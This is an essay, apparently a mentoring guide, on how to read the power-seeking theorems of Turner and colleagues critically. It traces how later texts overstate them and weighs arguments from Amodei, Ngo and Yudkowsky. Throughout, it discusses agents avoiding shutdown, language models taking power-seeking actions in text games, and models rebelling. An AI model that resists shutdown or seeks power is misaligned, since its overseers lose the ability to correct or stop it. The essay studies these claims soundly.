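Fay could make this premise refutable by giving models of increasing ability a task in two versions. In the second, the usual method fails, and the model has enough information to see this. A system that chooses by predicted results will change its method, while one that relies on habit will keep using the old one. The premise would be weakened if more capable models didn't change method more often. The test isn't decisive, because a model could also learn the habit of checking whether its method will work.

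Clark includes this step in his own paper by listing four findings that would count against his argument. He says that researchers could test for one today, but that the other three need tools that don't exist yet.

An untestable premise can still be true. Ngo and colleagues defend reasoning about problems before anyone has observed them cleanly, because nobody can formally verify what a large network will do and new abilities may appear with little warning. These are good reasons to write such premises down and act cautiously on some of them, but not to treat them as proved.

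### Trace a citation back to the theorem

In the last exercise, mentees trace a claim from the theorem through later texts. For each text, they ask what the new sentence adds, what it drops, and whether the earlier source supports it.

The trace starts with the introduction to the 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues. They define optimal policies as "tending to" take an action when it is optimal for most reward functions. They then say they expect future work to translate the theory to "learned, real-world policies", so at this point nobody has claimed to have proved anything about a trained system.

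| Text | Claim | Adds | Drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2021 title | "Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power" | The everyday word "power" | All conditions on the environment |
| The 2021 abstract | Certain symmetries are sufficient, and exist in many environments where the agent can be shut down | A judgement about how common the symmetries are | The definition of "most" as a count |
| The 2021 discussion | Agents that maximize average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them" | People who try to switch the agent off | The symmetries |
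| Ngo and colleagues | Optimal policies for "random reward functions" tend to move to high-power states | Random drawing of reward functions | The symmetries, though "wide class" of environments remains |
| Ngo and colleagues, next sentence | The results extend to some sub-optimal policies and to agents that learn goals | Agents with learned goals | Retargetability and the assumptions about training |
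| *The Veto Variable* | Power-seeking is "proven or measured" where proof and measurement are now possible | Measurements in gridworlds | The exact form of the symmetries |

The title is a fair summary for readers who know the definitions, and it keeps the word "optimal". The abstract is harder to read correctly because it describes two results, one about keeping options open and one about where an agent ends up. Later in the paper, Turner and colleagues say that the symmetries needed for the first are "hard-to-satisfy" and that the second applies to many common environments. Someone who reads only the abstract will probably apply "many" to both. Turner and colleagues also warn, in a footnote to the definition of "most", that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others, but the abstract leaves this out.

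The sentence in the discussion goes furthest beyond the theorems, because the formal model contains no people to stop. A few paragraphs later, Turner and colleagues admit that they don't yet formally understand "if, when, or why" policies that seek POWER tend to disempower other agents. A later writer could cite the paper for either passage.

The paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann first appeared in 2022, but the passage in the table comes from a later revision that cites work from 2023 and 2024. The phrase "random reward functions" is accurate if the rewards for different states are independent draws from the same distribution. It isn't accurate for every distribution, and the theorem guarantees only the count. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann also describe a state's power as its "average value", omitting that this is the value an optimal agent could get, and the keypad example shows how much that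 omission can matter.

The sentence about extensions affects readers most. It mentions Krakovna and Kramar's result on learned goals but omits its assumption that training picks evenly from all the goals compatible with the training data, which is the assumption critics reject. Ngo had earlier told Turner that thinking about optimal policies was misguided, so he knew the objection well, but a survey paragraph leaves little space for it.

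The same paragraph also reports that language models trained to maximize their score in text-based games took the most power-seeking actions. Nothing in the sentence suggests that the researchers measured POWER. Later, Ngo and colleagues argue that misaligned systems would gain power at humanity's expense, partly because many kinds of power, such as military power, are zero-sum. They present this as an expectation, but by then the meaning of "power" has changed from an average over reward functions to things like military strength, and a reader could easily think that the theorem covers both.

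Clark's preprint, dated August 2026, restores some of the lost qualifications. He quotes the 2021 abstract, notes that the theorem covers most reward functions and "not literally all", and says that "tends to" describes goals in general and not any particular agent. He also explains that he uses "optionality" informally for POWER, and that his own claim about individual goals rests on a separate derivation. In his introduction, he says more loosely that the literature on power-seeking and related failures shows "measurable, predictable" properties of current systems. That is a stronger claim than he makes later, when he leaves open whether leading AI systems represent shutdown as a cost.

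The trace also unexpectedly turned up two different wordings of Bostrom's 2012 statement of instrumental convergence. Turner and colleagues quote it as saying that "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents" will probably pursue the same means, while Clark quotes it as saying "many intelligent agents". At least one of them must have taken the wording from somewhere else, and Fay would need to check Bostrom's paper to find out which.

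TurnTrout gives a rougher history of the idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that maximize reward. He suspects that control theorists in the 1950s reasonably spoke of "minimizing cost" in their own problems, that researchers in the 1990s turned this into a statement about the purpose of reinforcement learning, and that Bostrom repeated it in 2014. He labels this a guess, and to support it he would have to find the sentences in the sources, as Fay did.

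A trace can show that a citation doesn't support a claim, but the claim may still be true for other reasons. Tracing is also slow and can turn into a hunt for careless phrases, so Fay should spend her time on the sentences that other people rely on.

### Amodei's complaint about proof

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of AI, on 26 January 2026. One of its arguments bears directly on Fay's sentence. Amodei says that people who think AI will inevitably seek power have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof.

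Amodei has in mind the argument that developers train one model on many tasks in many environments, that gaining power helps with all of them, and that the model will "generalize the lesson" and seek power in the real world. Turner and colleagues instead hold one environment fixed and vary the reward function. Their theorems could give some support to the claim that power helps with many tasks, but they don't model how a trained model generalizes from those tasks. Anyone who cited them as proof of this argument would be making the mistake Amodei describes.

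In his view, one of the most important hidden assumptions is that a model must pursue one narrow, coherent goal. He says his company's research has found that models are much more complicated and inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they learned from. This evidence is relevant, but it concerns existing models and comes from a company that sells them.

One critic replied that power-seeking is a well-supported pattern in markets, games and biology, and that a system without it wouldn't be powerful enough for what people want. Another reader defended Amodei by arguing that a programming agent might understand that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing the software and still just write the code, because its training shaped it to do that. Both arguments rely on a bridging premise that no theorem proves. The critic claims that useful power requires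 power-seeking, and the defender claims that training can keep shaping systems this way as they become more capable.

Amodei himself thinks a milder worry is justified. He says that models behave strangely for many reasons, and that some of this behaviour will be coherent and persistent and some will be destructive. A model might learn to rebel from science fiction, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else. Fay could test this argument too. It leaves out what fraction of the strange behaviour is coherent and persistent and what fraction is destructive, and the danger depends on how far the two overlap. But Amodei concludes only that the risk is real, which needs much less support than the claim that disaster is inevitable.

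### Homework that nobody knows how to set

In the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo asks what a utility function is defined over for a human. Yudkowsky answers that to understand utility as he does, Ngo would have to do "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". He then suggests an exercise to repeat a few dozen times, which is to take an agent, perhaps a human, whose choices supposedly can't fit expected utility, and work out how to pump money from it or find money it would pass up.

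He thinks most people have never used a simple, deep generalization that correctly covers cases where it doesn't obviously apply, so they hear "this is really expected utility" as the kind of remark people make when they blame capitalism for everything, which predicts nothing because it could explain any event. In his view, practice with the formalism gives people an intuition that reading about it can't.

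Turner now blames a mistaken picture of reward for his work on the power-seeking theorems. He writes that he had to rederive a large part of his views on alignment to remove the errors, and that getting rid of ingrained ways of thinking takes serious effort. Proving theorems about reward maximizers every day may make it harder to notice that a trained network isn't one.

Neither account settles the question, since each is one researcher's report on himself. Someone who starts to see expected utility everywhere might have learned a deep truth or acquired a habit, and both would feel the same to them. Ngo sought better evidence, asking how far successful predictions in economics support expected utility theory. Yudkowsky answered that the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence. Apollo shows that people can plan towards a distant goal with great precision, but not that they had a single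 utility function or that a trained network will have one.

The disagreement is partly about which kind of formal work to do. Turner's argument against treating reward as a goal also came from formal work, a close reading of the equations that update a network. It corrected him because those equations describe what training does, while his theorems assumed that training had already produced an optimal agent.

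Yudkowsky's homework has a flaw that a mentor could fix. If every agent on the list can be money-pumped, the student will learn that money pumps always exist. Dan, who has circular preferences about sugar, belongs on the list, but so do Ella, who can avoid every loss, and the board of directors whose votes form a cycle. The student should have to say which agents can lose money, and under what assumptions, before hearing the answer.

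A researcher could test the two views by having one group of students do such exercises and another read about the same results. Both groups would then judge which conclusions follow from theorems they hadn't seen before, and predict how some trained systems behave. The predictions matter most, because a student could become very good at money-pump arguments without getting better at predicting what systems do.

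### Two opposite mistakes

Fay has claimed too much, which is the more common mistake for someone who has just finished a proof. She can keep her sentence if she puts the conditions back in: "In models where shutdown is one of several permanent endings, and possible goals are spread evenly over those endings, an agent that plans perfectly for the long run will usually avoid shutdown." She can then add that nobody knows whether training produces such goals or such planning. If the second sentence seems to undermine the first, she was relying on something she hadn't proved.

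A student should check where her confidence comes from. If she already believed that AI systems resist shutdown before she saw the theorem, she should ask how much the proof changed her mind and which premise it supported. The proof may have removed one doubt and left the others unchanged.

The opposite mistake is to say that a theorem about optimal agents has no bearing on real agents because they aren't optimal. Yudkowsky objected to a similar remark by Ngo, that abstractions become messier in contact with the real world. He called it a truism from which you learn very little unless you can predict which way the messiness will push things. Ngo thought it predictably pushes away from the abstraction, and his objections to optimal policies are good examples. Yudkowsky's demand is still reasonable. A student who wants to dismiss a theorem should name the idealization, say how the conclusion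 changes without it, and find out whether someone has already tried removing it. Turner and Tadepalli have done so for optimality, and their result still holds for retargetable decision rules.

An idealized model is also enough to refute some claims. Suppose a colleague tells Fay that a machine could have no reason to avoid being switched off unless someone had built in a human-like fear of death. The agents in her model have no such fear, yet for most reward functions their best policy is still to avoid being switched off. This one model is enough to refute the colleague's claim, though it would take much more to show that any real machine will resist.
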